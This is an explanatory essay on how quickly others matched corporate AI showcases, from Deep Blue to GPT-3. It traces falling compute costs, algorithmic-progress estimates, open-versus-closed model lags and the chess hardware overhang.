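# Corporate AI Showcases and How Quickly Others Matched Them, from Deep Blue to Claude Mythos

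## What counts as a showcase and as a reproduction

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. The machine filled two cabinets and used 480 custom chess chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue II*. In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires ahead of three grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

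Deep Blue was an early example of a company publicly showing an artificial intelligence (AI) system doing something no machine had done before. Later examples include IBM's quiz player Watson, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, OpenAI's text-writing model GPT-3 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted access to because of its hacking skill. In many of these cases others later reached the same level, some within months on similar equipment and some after years on far cheaper equipment. The record of who did so, and how fast, is some of the best evidence available on whether a dangerous ability would stay with the company that first had it.

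### Showcases and their audiences

A showcase is a company's public demonstration of a new AI capability, staged for an audience beyond researchers. Deep Blue's 1997 match qualifies because more than two hundred reporters covered it, along with television crews from around the world, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Pocket Fritz's victory does not qualify, because computers had been beating grandmasters since the late 1980s. A breakthrough that appears only in a scientific paper does not count either, at least until the company demonstrates it publicly.

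Most technology demonstrations are more modest than Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. The sociologist Claude Rosental observed a one-day investment conference in Jerusalem in 2020 with more than 23,000 registered participants. Startup founders gave demonstrations to find investors, partners and clients, politicians attended to associate themselves with progress, and journalists took pictures. In one demonstration, an actor playing an 80-year-old man fell over on stage, and a screen showed a Wi-Fi device alerting his son. The audience saw the device work once, under conditions its maker had chosen. Kasparov was trying to beat Deep Blue, under tournament time controls. A match against a strong opponent who is trying to win is much better evidence of ability than a scripted scene, which may be one reason companies have so often picked games.

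Customers are the obvious audience, though a company may showcase something other than the product it sells. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) treated the tournament as the program's launch and offered readers the previous version for €49.99. IBM had no chess computer to sell, and its company history *Deep Blue* connects the match to drug research, financial risk and the search for patterns in large databases, all of which need big computers. Investors can take a showcase as a sign that research spending produces results, and researchers looking for a job may take it as a sign of where good work is being done. Governments watch as buyers, funders and regulators. Rivals also watch, whether or not the company had them in mind.

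Showcases with the same format can send completely different messages. *Deep new* (Bory, 2019) compares Deep Blue's 1997 match with AlphaGo's games against the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. IBM and the broadcasters presented the first as a struggle between humankind and an obscure, humanlike machine, while DeepMind and the media presented the second as a fruitful cooperation with a transparent program that played quite unlike a human. Bory argues that stories built on beauty and trust can affect how readily people accept intelligent systems in everyday life, and DeepMind had reason to care about that.

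### What a company gives away regardless

A company chooses the message of its showcase but has much less control over what a competent engineer will infer from it. The engineer learns that the result is possible, and can often work out roughly what it cost and which approach succeeded. For example, anyone who knew in 1997 that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second could tell that it won by searching on an enormous scale, and could start to estimate the hardware required.

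The atomic bomb is a useful precedent for how much it can help to know that something is possible. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, argued that the destruction of Hiroshima revealed the biggest secret, which was that such a weapon was possible and the United States had made one. Many Allied and German scientists had doubted that anyone could turn nuclear fission into a weapon, or had thought the attempt too expensive for wartime. After August 1945, anyone starting a bomb program knew that a bomb could be built.

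Knowing that a bomb was possible was not enough to build one. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It had help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, so the delay is a poor measure of how much it helped just to know that a bomb could be built. Shapin borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing-that (facts, theories, drawings) and knowing-how (the practical skill that people carry with them and seldom write down). A bomb also requires uranium or plutonium and the plants to process it. American officials disagreed for years about which of these three requirements to guard.

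The same division appears in AI. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model, in May 2020. A language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then write it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, concluded that DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and computers to build something similar, but lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that making them bigger brought such predictable gains. Among the things that sped up imitation, the study ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first, ahead of sponsored computing and free software tools. It estimated that, without the relevant publications, another six months would have passed before anyone else produced a model as capable as GPT-3 or found the regularities behind it. The estimate ranges from one month to eighteen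 and rests on one researcher's judgement of what people would otherwise have done.

### Reproduction and lag

A reproduction occurs when another actor reaches the same level on the same task, by any method. This is broader than Rethink Priorities' definition of "replication", which requires a model with an identical design, trained from scratch, that scores within 2 percent of the original on the same benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers). The narrow definition suits a study of how designs spread. The broad one is more useful to anyone worried about the spread of an ability, since a hacking tool does the same damage whether or not its maker copied the original design.

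The lag is the time between a showcase and its reproduction, and it means little without a statement of who did the reproducing and on what hardware. Three dates are worth finding for every showcase:

- when a well-funded rival matched it;
- when an academic or volunteer group did;
- when it ran on hardware that an ordinary person owns.

The difference between training a model and running it helps explain why these dates can be years apart. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers (175 billion of them in GPT-3) that determine its output. The developer has the model work through a vast body of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions. Running the model means using the finished parameters to answer a request. Training takes far more compute, the arithmetic operations a computer performs, than answering a request does. Rethink Priorities counted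 a model as similar to GPT-3 only if its training took at least 10^23 operations. At the speed IBM gives for Deep Blue, 11.38 billion operations a second, that would take about 280,000 years.

Developing a large language model costs far more than running one that has already been released. Rethink Priorities estimated that the compute for developing GPT-3, including trial and error, cost about $49 million, with a plausible range of $15 million to $130 million. Once someone has trained and released such a model, renting the machines to run one copy for a day costs about $240, and the copy can produce 150 million English words in that time.

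These costs explain GPT-3's lags. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta completed a deliberate copy, OPT-175B, after 23 months. Rethink Priorities was 85 percent confident that, in the first two years, no university, very small company or independent group had produced a comparable model on its own. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried to replicate GPT-3 without success. The main obstacle was access to compute, followed by a shortage of people who had trained models at that scale.

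Running these models on ordinary hardware was a separate problem. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model the size of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card of 2025, holds 32. Home users therefore had to wait for much smaller models of equal ability, which now arrive quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that a single RTX 5090, at under $2,500, could run models as good as the best of six to twelve months earlier.

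Home use also depends on permission. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters ("weights") of an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's service. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed, letting customers send it requests but not download its parameters. Meta took a middle course with OPT-175B, giving its parameters to researchers who applied. The BigScience project made BLOOM, a model of similar size, open to all. The distinction affects control as much as convenience, because a developer can cut off a customer of a closed model but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

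Even a well-documented lag depends on the dates chosen for its start and end. Gopher's lag is seven months if measured from the publication of GPT-3 to when DeepMind had the model, but 19 months if measured to DeepMind's public announcement in December 2021.

### Judging whether two systems are at the same level

In chess the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. The difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a player stands d points above an opponent, the expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

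E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal players expect 0.5, and a player 200 points ahead expects 0.76.

The Buenos Aires tournament is a worked example. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page by the makers of the chess engine inside Pocket Fritz, gives the phone a rating of 2600, and its ten opponents averaged 2427. The difference is 173 points, so E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.4325)), or about 0.73. The phone was therefore expected to score about 7.3 points out of ten, and it scored 9.5.

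The same formula gives an expected score of 9.5 for a player rated about 2938, which is 511 points above the opponents' average. The makers advertised this "performance rating" as higher than Kasparov's peak. A rougher formula, common in chess, adds 400 points to the opponent's rating for each win and subtracts 400 for each loss before averaging, and it gives only 2787 for the same ten games. The Argentine newspaper La Nación compared the phone's play to that of one of the world's fifty best players, which is well below what the makers' figure implies. The 2600 rating is also uncertain, since HIARCS puts the phone at 2800 elsewhere on the same page, and a score of 9 would be no surprise at that rating. Ten games are too few to settle how strong the phone was. Elo ratings are also comparable only among players in the same pool, and Deep Blue and the phone never met.

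Still, chess is the easy case, because the task is so narrow that a program's results measure nearly all of its ability. A language model can attempt almost anything that people do with text, and a benchmark tests only a small part of that. Developers can also tune a model to a well-known test, and the questions can end up in its training data, so a model may match a rival's score without being as capable overall.

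Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post analysing 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. The private figure is probably the better guide to what the models can do, although it rests on eight benchmarks and on some discretion in deciding which models count as equals. A reply under the post accepts that some of the thresholds "may be judgement calls". The home-computer estimate needs similar caution, because small open models are especially likely to be tuned for particular tests, and Epoch AI itself warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer.

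The famous cases are not a random sample of what AI companies have shown. People remember a demonstration because it drew attention, which Rethink Priorities ranked first among the causes of imitation. Lags for well-known showcases may therefore be shorter than those for abilities that few people noticed or wanted. An average of known lags also leaves out abilities that nobody has yet reproduced, which makes copying look faster than it is. Secrecy can make copying look slower. DeepMind eventually described Gopher, but a laboratory that matches a rival and never mentions it leaves no date to record.

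## Why the cost of a given capability falls

The cost of training a model to a given level falls every year, so smaller organisations can later match some showcases that only one company could afford at first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this process and explains how the first company can stay ahead while others catch up with its earlier work.

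### From money to performance

A developer starts with a sum of money, i, and spends it on chips or rented computers. This gives a compute budget, b, counted in operations. How many operations the money buys depends on the hardware, which the model represents as a function f_h:

b = f_h(i)

Training turns those operations into a model with some level of performance, p. How far the budget goes depends on the training method, or algorithmic efficiency, f_a:

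p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance from capability. Performance is what a developer can measure directly, such as loss, which is how badly a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving a programming problem. Performance tends to improve smoothly as compute grows, but a capability can appear abruptly.

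Both functions improve over time, because chips deliver more operations per dollar and researchers find methods that need fewer operations for the same result. If f_c stands for the two conversions combined, then for any sum of money

f_c(i) next year > f_c(i) this year.

### The access effect and the performance effect

If a developer spends the same amount every year, the inequality above implies that each year's model is better than the last. This is the performance effect. If the developer wants only last year's performance, a smaller budget is enough, because last year's budget would now buy more than that. This is the access effect. Epoch AI describes the same thing with a curve of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, which also makes it higher at any given amount of compute.

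In this model, leaders stay ahead as long as they spend more, because more money buys more performance in any given year. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors (a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual) and an imaginary Capability X, which requires a fixed level of performance. The large investor reaches X first, then the company, then the individual, by which time the large investor's performance is well above what X requires.

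The model also gives a formula for the lag. If the cost of a fixed level halves every T months, and the pioneer spent R times as much as the follower can, the follower must wait

lag = T × log2(R).

With T at six months, a follower with a tenth of the pioneer's budget waits about 20 months, and one with a thousandth waits about five years. The formula does not include the pioneer's later spending, so a company that extends its lead does not delay others from matching an ability it has already shown.

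### How fast the cost has fallen

Pilz and colleagues studied the cost of training programs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. Training a program to classify the photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. Hardware accounts for part of the fall, since the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms contributed more, halving the compute needed for this test roughly every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

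The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on predicting text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They fitted an equation relating loss to model size, training data and publication date, in which the date term captures how much less compute a newer model needs for the same loss. They estimated that the compute required halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year gives a wider interval, about 2 to 22 months at 90 percent confidence.

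More recent estimates mostly agree with the central figure. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares it with two others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, or a halving every six months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the price of running models rather than training them. After removing the fall in hardware prices, it estimated an improvement of about threefold a year, or a halving every seven and a half months. For hardware, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a doubling time of 2.25 years for top data-centre chips, slightly longer than the older figure.

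*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a far higher estimate. The paper looked only at models that set a record for the least training compute at some level of capability. It estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level fell about 60-fold a year, halving every two months.

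*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found something similar for record-setting models. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, scored on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The compute needed for a modest score of 15 percent fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. But progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed only 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, halving it about every seven months.

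The two kinds of estimate probably measure different things. The slower rate is roughly how fast a typical developer's methods improve. The faster rate comes from records for the smallest model to reach a given score, and each record is the best of many attempts, perhaps helped by narrow tuning or a stronger model's outputs. The faster rate is useful for judging whether anyone at all might reproduce an ability, but it is a poor guide to what one particular group could do.

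### A worked example

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today, hardware doubles in value for money every 24 months, and algorithms double in efficiency every 8.4 months. The two rates add:

1/24 + 1/8.4 = 0.161 doublings a month, or one doubling every 6.2 months.

Three years contain 5.8 such doublings, and 2^5.8 is about 55, so the same result would cost about $1.8 million. Most of the drop comes from better algorithms, which alone would bring the cost down to about $5 million, compared with about $35 million for better hardware alone.

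The answer depends heavily on the algorithmic rate. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives a range of 5.3 to 13 months and credits it to Ho and colleagues, but their preprint has the slightly wider interval above. The table shows the calculation for each range.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Compute halves every | Cost of the $100 million run after three years |
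|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, central figure | 8.4 months | $1.8 million |
| Range in Kembery | 5.3 to 13 months | $0.3 million to $5 million |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint interval | 4.5 to 14.3 months | $0.14 million to $6 million |
| Ho and colleagues, conference interval | 2 to 22 months | $135 to $11 million |
| MIRI | 2 months | $135 |

The $135 figure is not credible. Ho and colleagues warn that their trend is not good evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones, because some improvements work only at large scale. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain.

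Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) support the warning. At about 10^15 operations, a tiny training run, all the tested innovations combined gave only a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, a type of network common before 2017. At 10^16 operations the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than hardware progress over the same period. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72 percent of the gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. A smooth halving time therefore averages out a few large jumps, and a three-year forecast depends partly on whether another one occurs.

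### Where the model breaks

Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions, which they relax later in their paper. The first is that every actor's spending stays constant, but the leaders' spending has soared. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the facilities behind it between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals cover more than training, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of a single run. But if the leader's budget keeps growing and the follower's does not, R in the lag formula rises, and the follower takes longer to reach each new frontier than the one before.

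The second assumption is that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, and their internal teams probably pay less for them than outsiders do. Mertens and colleagues tested for such private advantages and found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. The advantage showed mainly in small, efficient models. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The training compute of many closed models had to be estimated from outside, but the main result held when the team left those models out. Secrecy can therefore slow followers down, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that followers keep gaining as long as some progress reaches the whole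 field.

Data and skill matter too. Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that everyone has enough training data, which is not true in fields where one company holds the good data. They also treat compute as the main determinant of results, though they acknowledge that large training runs need talented engineers. The worked example leaves out the engineers' salaries and the cost of failed attempts.

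The third assumption, that actors can use only the models they train themselves, makes the predicted spread too slow. A follower can pay for access to a closed model, download an open-weight one or steal a model's parameters, all without a training budget. This may be one reason the measured gaps between open and closed models are much shorter than the formula suggests for a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget.

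### Whether the leaders' advantage lasts

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep their performance advantage unless they hit a ceiling or the returns to extra compute shrink quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that returns already shrink fast enough for the advantage to fade. They start from an equation for the best loss, L, that a language model can reach with compute C:

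L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Because the exponent is small, doubling compute removes only about 10 percent of the loss above that level.

The "meek" developer in their model spends $1,000 on training every year. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The difference in loss grows at first, peaks, and then declines. Calling the yearly growth factors g_h for hardware, g_a for algorithms and g_i for the leader's spending, and the exponent α = 0.155, the peak comes after

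t = ln[ ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a) ] / (α × ln g_i).

With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks after about 3.3 years. *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article by Murray from MIT's business school, puts the peak at roughly five years. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, moves it to about ten. In the main case, after ten years the leader is spending about $340 million against the follower's $1,000, and the difference in loss is less than half its peak.

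A small difference in loss can still matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic, which makes up a tiny share of text but requires a model to learn the rules. They are unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data, since those models may go beyond imitating human text. Their own evidence is mixed. The best models under a fixed usage price were quickly catching up with the best overall on MMLU-Pro, but the gap looked constant or growing when they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute.

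Fogelson and colleagues, including all three "Meek Models" researchers, later worked out when convergence should occur. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100 percent on a test, the follower's score always approaches the leader's in the long run. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. The same ability can be measured either way. A programmer who wants short pieces of code to be correct will eventually find cheap and expensive models almost equally good, but one who wants to hand over ever longer tasks will keep preferring the expensive one. Similarly, a phone can now beat any human at chess, even if a larger computer could beat the phone.

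Scores can also converge while the lag grows. At the growth rates Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer on a fixed budget advances at about 55 percent of the leader's speed. After ten years it reaches the level the leader had after five and a half, a lag of four and a half years. That lag may hardly show on a test with a maximum score, but it could be decisive in a contest between attackers and defenders, where a small advantage can be enough to win.

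## Deep Blue and the move of champion chess to ordinary computers

Chess is a good test of how falling costs spread an ability, because the task stayed the same while machines and programs improved. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2006 a commercial program beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, on a computer with two standard Intel processors. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the change and better programming for the rest, and surviving records allow a rough estimate of each.

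### How Deep Blue chose its moves

A chess program looks ahead by listing its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those, building a branching tree of possible positions. Hsu (1999), the engineer who designed Deep Blue's chips, traced the method to a design Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming that each side will pick the move that is best for itself. If one move allows replies worth +3 and −1 to the computer, and another allows replies worth 0 and +1, the computer plays the second, because the opponent would answer the first with −1 and the second with 0.

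The full tree is far too large to search, so the program stops after a set number of plies (a ply is one player's move) and estimates who is winning with a formula called the evaluation function, which usually measures the advantage in pawns. Stopping at a fixed depth can mislead the program. It might stop just after its queen takes a pawn and miss that the opponent takes the queen next. Programs avoid this by following captures until the position is quiet. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this extra search helped as much as searching four plies deeper. The extra search multiplies the number of positions by only two to four, while four ordinary plies multiply it by up to a thousand.

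Another standard technique, alpha-beta pruning, drops bad moves early. Once the program finds that a move loses the queen for nothing, it can skip the opponent's other replies to that move. If the program looks at the best moves first, it can search about twice as deep with the same computation.

Deep Blue ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 nodes, each controlling 16 chess chips. In a typical 12-ply search, one node searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 nodes searched the next four, bringing the number to about a million, and the chips searched the last four plies and the captures beyond them. The software on the nodes covered less than 1 percent of the positions, but it controlled which lines were searched more deeply. Along forcing lines, such as a series of checks, it reached about 40 plies.

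Deep Blue's famous speed of 200 million positions a second is closer to its pace in quiet positions than to its average. In a 2001 paper, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine at IBM, reported speeds of about 100 million in tactical positions and an average of 126 million for the longer searches of the 1997 match.

The chips also computed the evaluation function, which covered about 8,000 features of a position, including king safety and pawn structure. The team weighted each feature and could change the weights between games. Much of the chess knowledge in the function came from grandmasters. Joel Benjamin, who worked with the team full-time, noticed that Deep Blue exchanged pawns too early when the exchange would open a column for its rook. According to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times article, he concluded that the program should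 award points for the rook's placement before the column opened.

The version of Deep Blue that lost 4–2 to Kasparov in 1996 had 216 chips and about 6,400 features. IBM more than doubled the number of chips for the rematch, but the team judged the search already good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function. Most of the search methods came from earlier programs. Competitors mainly lacked the money for the chips and the grandmasters' time.

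### What IBM wanted from the match

Deep Blue's chess chips were unique, but the computer they ran in, the RS/6000 SP, was a regular product that IBM wanted to sell. IndustryWeek reported that more than 2,800 sites used similar systems for scientific and commercial work. In its 1997 annual report, IBM told shareholders that Deep Blue had shown a company "energized by tackling 'grand' challenges", which would now turn to practical problems such as weather forecasting. In September 1997, IBM announced a 58 percent faster RS/6000 SP, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 2nd*. The match was limited as evidence for customers, though, because most of Deep Blue's computing power came from chips that could only play chess.

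IBM estimated that the 1996 match brought it over $250 million of free advertising and the rematch $500 million of free publicity, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997). Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, put the cost of staging the rematch at about $5 million. IBM's estimate for the rematch is about a hundred times that cost, but it is a notional value for press coverage and does not measure sales.

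IBM's share price is weaker evidence of the match's effect than it first appears, because nobody can separate that effect from the company's other financial news. Schaeffer and Plaat noted that the shares rose by more than $4 after Deep Blue won the second game and by more than $10 in all, to a record. But days before the match, according to the Wall Street Journal's *IBM boosts payout 14%, plans buyback* (1997), IBM had raised its dividend and announced a plan to buy back shares, and the price had gone up. A two-for-one share split also took effect on 9 May, two days before the last game, so a $10 rise in the old shares equals a $5 rise in the new ones. Over the whole year the shares rose 38 percent, while IBM spent $7.1 billion on buybacks and reported record earnings per share.

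There is even less evidence of extra sales. Soon after the match, the trade publication Tech Monitor found "scant evidence" that IBM had capitalised on its win. The company had talked for about eighteen months about chips, software and even consumer products from Deep Blue, but none had appeared. In the same annual report that praised Deep Blue, IBM conceded that it needed to do a better job of strengthening and positioning its servers, including the RS/6000 line.

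### From a supercomputer to a phone

Measuring the lag requires an estimate of Deep Blue's strength. Its 3½–2½ win over Kasparov, then rated 2820, puts it 58 points above him under the Elo formula, but six games are a small sample. Analysts soon found that Kasparov had resigned the second game in a drawn position. If he had drawn it, the match would have ended 3–3, implying no rating difference. He also lost the last game after a well-known opening blunder. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that he had played the better chess and that Deep Blue had yet to prove itself against other top grandmasters. IBM refused a rematch and dismantled the machine, so later programs could not play it. The practical test for them was whether they could draw a match with a world champion at tournament speed.

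Tournament speed matters because people make more mistakes in fast games. In 1998 the PC program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, 5–3 over eight games. Six of the games were fast, and Anand outscored Rebel 1½–½ in the two played at tournament speed.

In October 2002 Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in Bahrain. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in January 2003 and 2–2 with X3D Fritz that November. All three programs ran on commercially available computers. The organisers gave Kramnik advantages that Kasparov had lacked in 1997, including several months to practise against a copy of the program. Kasparov had not been able to study Deep Blue's recent games. Deep Fritz's draw with a well-prepared champion may therefore indicate about as much strength as Deep Blue's narrow win, which would make the lag about five and a half years.

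| Date | Program and hardware | Positions a second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue, supercomputer with 480 chess chips | 126 million on average | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| January 2003 | Deep Junior, commercial computer | 3 million | Drew 3–3 with Kasparov |
| June 2005 | Hydra, computer cluster with added chess hardware | about 150 million | Beat Michael Adams 5½–½ |
| December 2006 | Deep Fritz 10, two Intel Xeon processors | 8 million | Beat Kramnik 4–2 |
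| August 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, mobile phone | under 20,000 | Scored 9½ out of 10 in Buenos Aires |

Hydra's win over Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, was the most lopsided of these matches, but Hydra did not run on an ordinary computer. The project's patron was an Abu Dhabi sheikh. Hydra was a successor to Deep Blue in design, and it ran on a cluster of Intel processors with accelerator cards. These cards carried field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips that engineers can rewire for a particular job after manufacture.

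Deep Fritz's 2006 win over Kramnik is the clearest reproduction of Deep Blue's result on standard hardware, and it came nine and a half years later. Kramnik lost two games and drew four. One loss came when he overlooked a threat of immediate checkmate in an even position, so this match too was closer than its score. *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007) compared the $137.50 price of the program's home version with the roughly $5 million cost of IBM's feat. The comparison is loose, because the buyer also needed a computer and the $5 million matches the reported cost of staging the event.

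The phone's 2009 result is harder to judge because its opponents were rated from 2342 to 2522, so even the strongest was about 300 points below Kasparov in 1997. HIARCS advertised a performance rating of 2938, which matches the Elo formula, but others give 2898. The lower figure probably comes from the world chess federation's conversion table, which uses a bell curve and puts a 95 percent score 470 points above the opponents' average rating, at 2897. Either way, the phone had clearly reached grandmaster strength twelve years after Deep Blue's win, but it had not played anyone near champion strength.

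In 1999 Hsu wrote that a redesigned chess chip, made with a finer manufacturing process, could search about 30 million positions a second and might let a desktop computer or even a laptop defeat the world champion. He was right about the size of the machine. In October 2004 the program Fritz 8, running on a 1.7 GHz laptop, scored 3½ out of 4 against three grandmasters, including Ruslan Ponomariov, a former champion of the world chess federation. But Fritz used no chess chip. General-purpose processors and better software had made special hardware unnecessary, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik while searching about a quarter as many positions a second as Hsu had in mind.

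### Whether Deep Blue was ahead of the trend

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since the 1980s by playing them against one another on standard hardware at tournament speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the Association's year-end ratings of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and found no sudden jump worth at least ten years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years and coincided with both a switch to faster test computers and the arrival of a strong new program, Rybka 3.

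The list covers only programs on standard machines, so it leaves out Deep Blue. Its smooth curve cannot show whether Deep Blue itself was a leap. The curve has no jump after 1997, which suggests that IBM's success did not noticeably speed up progress in ordinary chess programs.

By a rough comparison, Deep Blue was about nine years ahead of home computers. It played at roughly Kasparov's level in 1997, and the best program on the list reached that level in about 2006. The top rating on the list was 1631 in 1984, so it rose by an average of about 55 points a year. An error of 55 points in Deep Blue's rating would therefore change the lead by about a year.

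Much of Deep Blue's lead came from money, but the speed of the 1997 machine was also an expected next step from its predecessors. Deep Thought, an earlier machine by Hsu and his colleagues, searched about 700,000 positions a second in 1988, when it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. The 1996 Deep Blue searched 50 to 100 million a second.

### Old computers with newer programs

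Chess also offers a way to measure a hardware overhang, which exists when computers are already powerful enough for some ability but nobody has yet found the algorithms. In an August 2020 post, *Measuring hardware overhang*, Michael Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level if it ran a much later program, the free Stockfish 8 from 2016.

Hippke imitated slower processors by limiting how many positions Stockfish could search on a modern computer. He then ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slowed versions of itself and several older programs, and worked out a rating for each speed. Using old benchmark results, he converted the speeds into MIPS (millions of instructions a second) and then into the approximate year when processors of that speed were on sale.

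The program's rating was about 3400 at 2019 speeds. It fell below 3000 when the speed dropped from 100,000 MIPS to a few thousand, and below 2850, Hippke's figure for Kasparov, at 68 MIPS. An Intel 486 processor running at 100 MHz, introduced in 1994, reaches about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, a desktop computer available three years before Deep Blue's win could have played at Kasparov's level if someone had written the software. Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

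The estimate has several weaknesses. Hippke kept memory at modern levels throughout, which he acknowledged may be unrealistic for very old machines. He thought the dates could be off by up to two years and the compute figures by perhaps 20 percent, though a 20 percent error is small compared with a hundredfold gap. The ratings also come from games between programs, so they may not predict exactly how the slowed Stockfish would do against a human champion.

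In July 2021 he repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time using direct measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors. He now found that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer, while the programs of the day needed one from about 2006, so the overhang was still about nine years.

The date is still uncertain. In the 2021 results, a rating of 2850 corresponds to roughly 80,000 positions a move. Hippke also lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 that searched 6,200 positions a second, or about 1.1 million in three minutes, the usual time for a tournament move. His results give a rating of about 3200 for that many positions. These figures put the date well before 1997, unless the games between programs overstate the strength of the slowed version.

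The 2021 results also show where better algorithms stop helping. At 17.5 million positions a move, Stockfish lost only 14 points when its search was halved. It lost 175 at around 100,000 positions and 335 at the slowest speeds. On a slow enough machine, even an excellent program plays badly, and Hippke doubted that future programs would widen the overhang beyond a factor of a thousand.

### How much came from hardware and how much from software

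Running the same program on different machines isolates the effect of hardware on speed. Stockfish 8 searched 6,200 positions a second on the 1995 Pentium and 71.5 million on a 2021 AMD processor. This 11,500-fold gain over 26 years amounts to a doubling every 1.9 years, close to the pace of AI chips in the general cost model.

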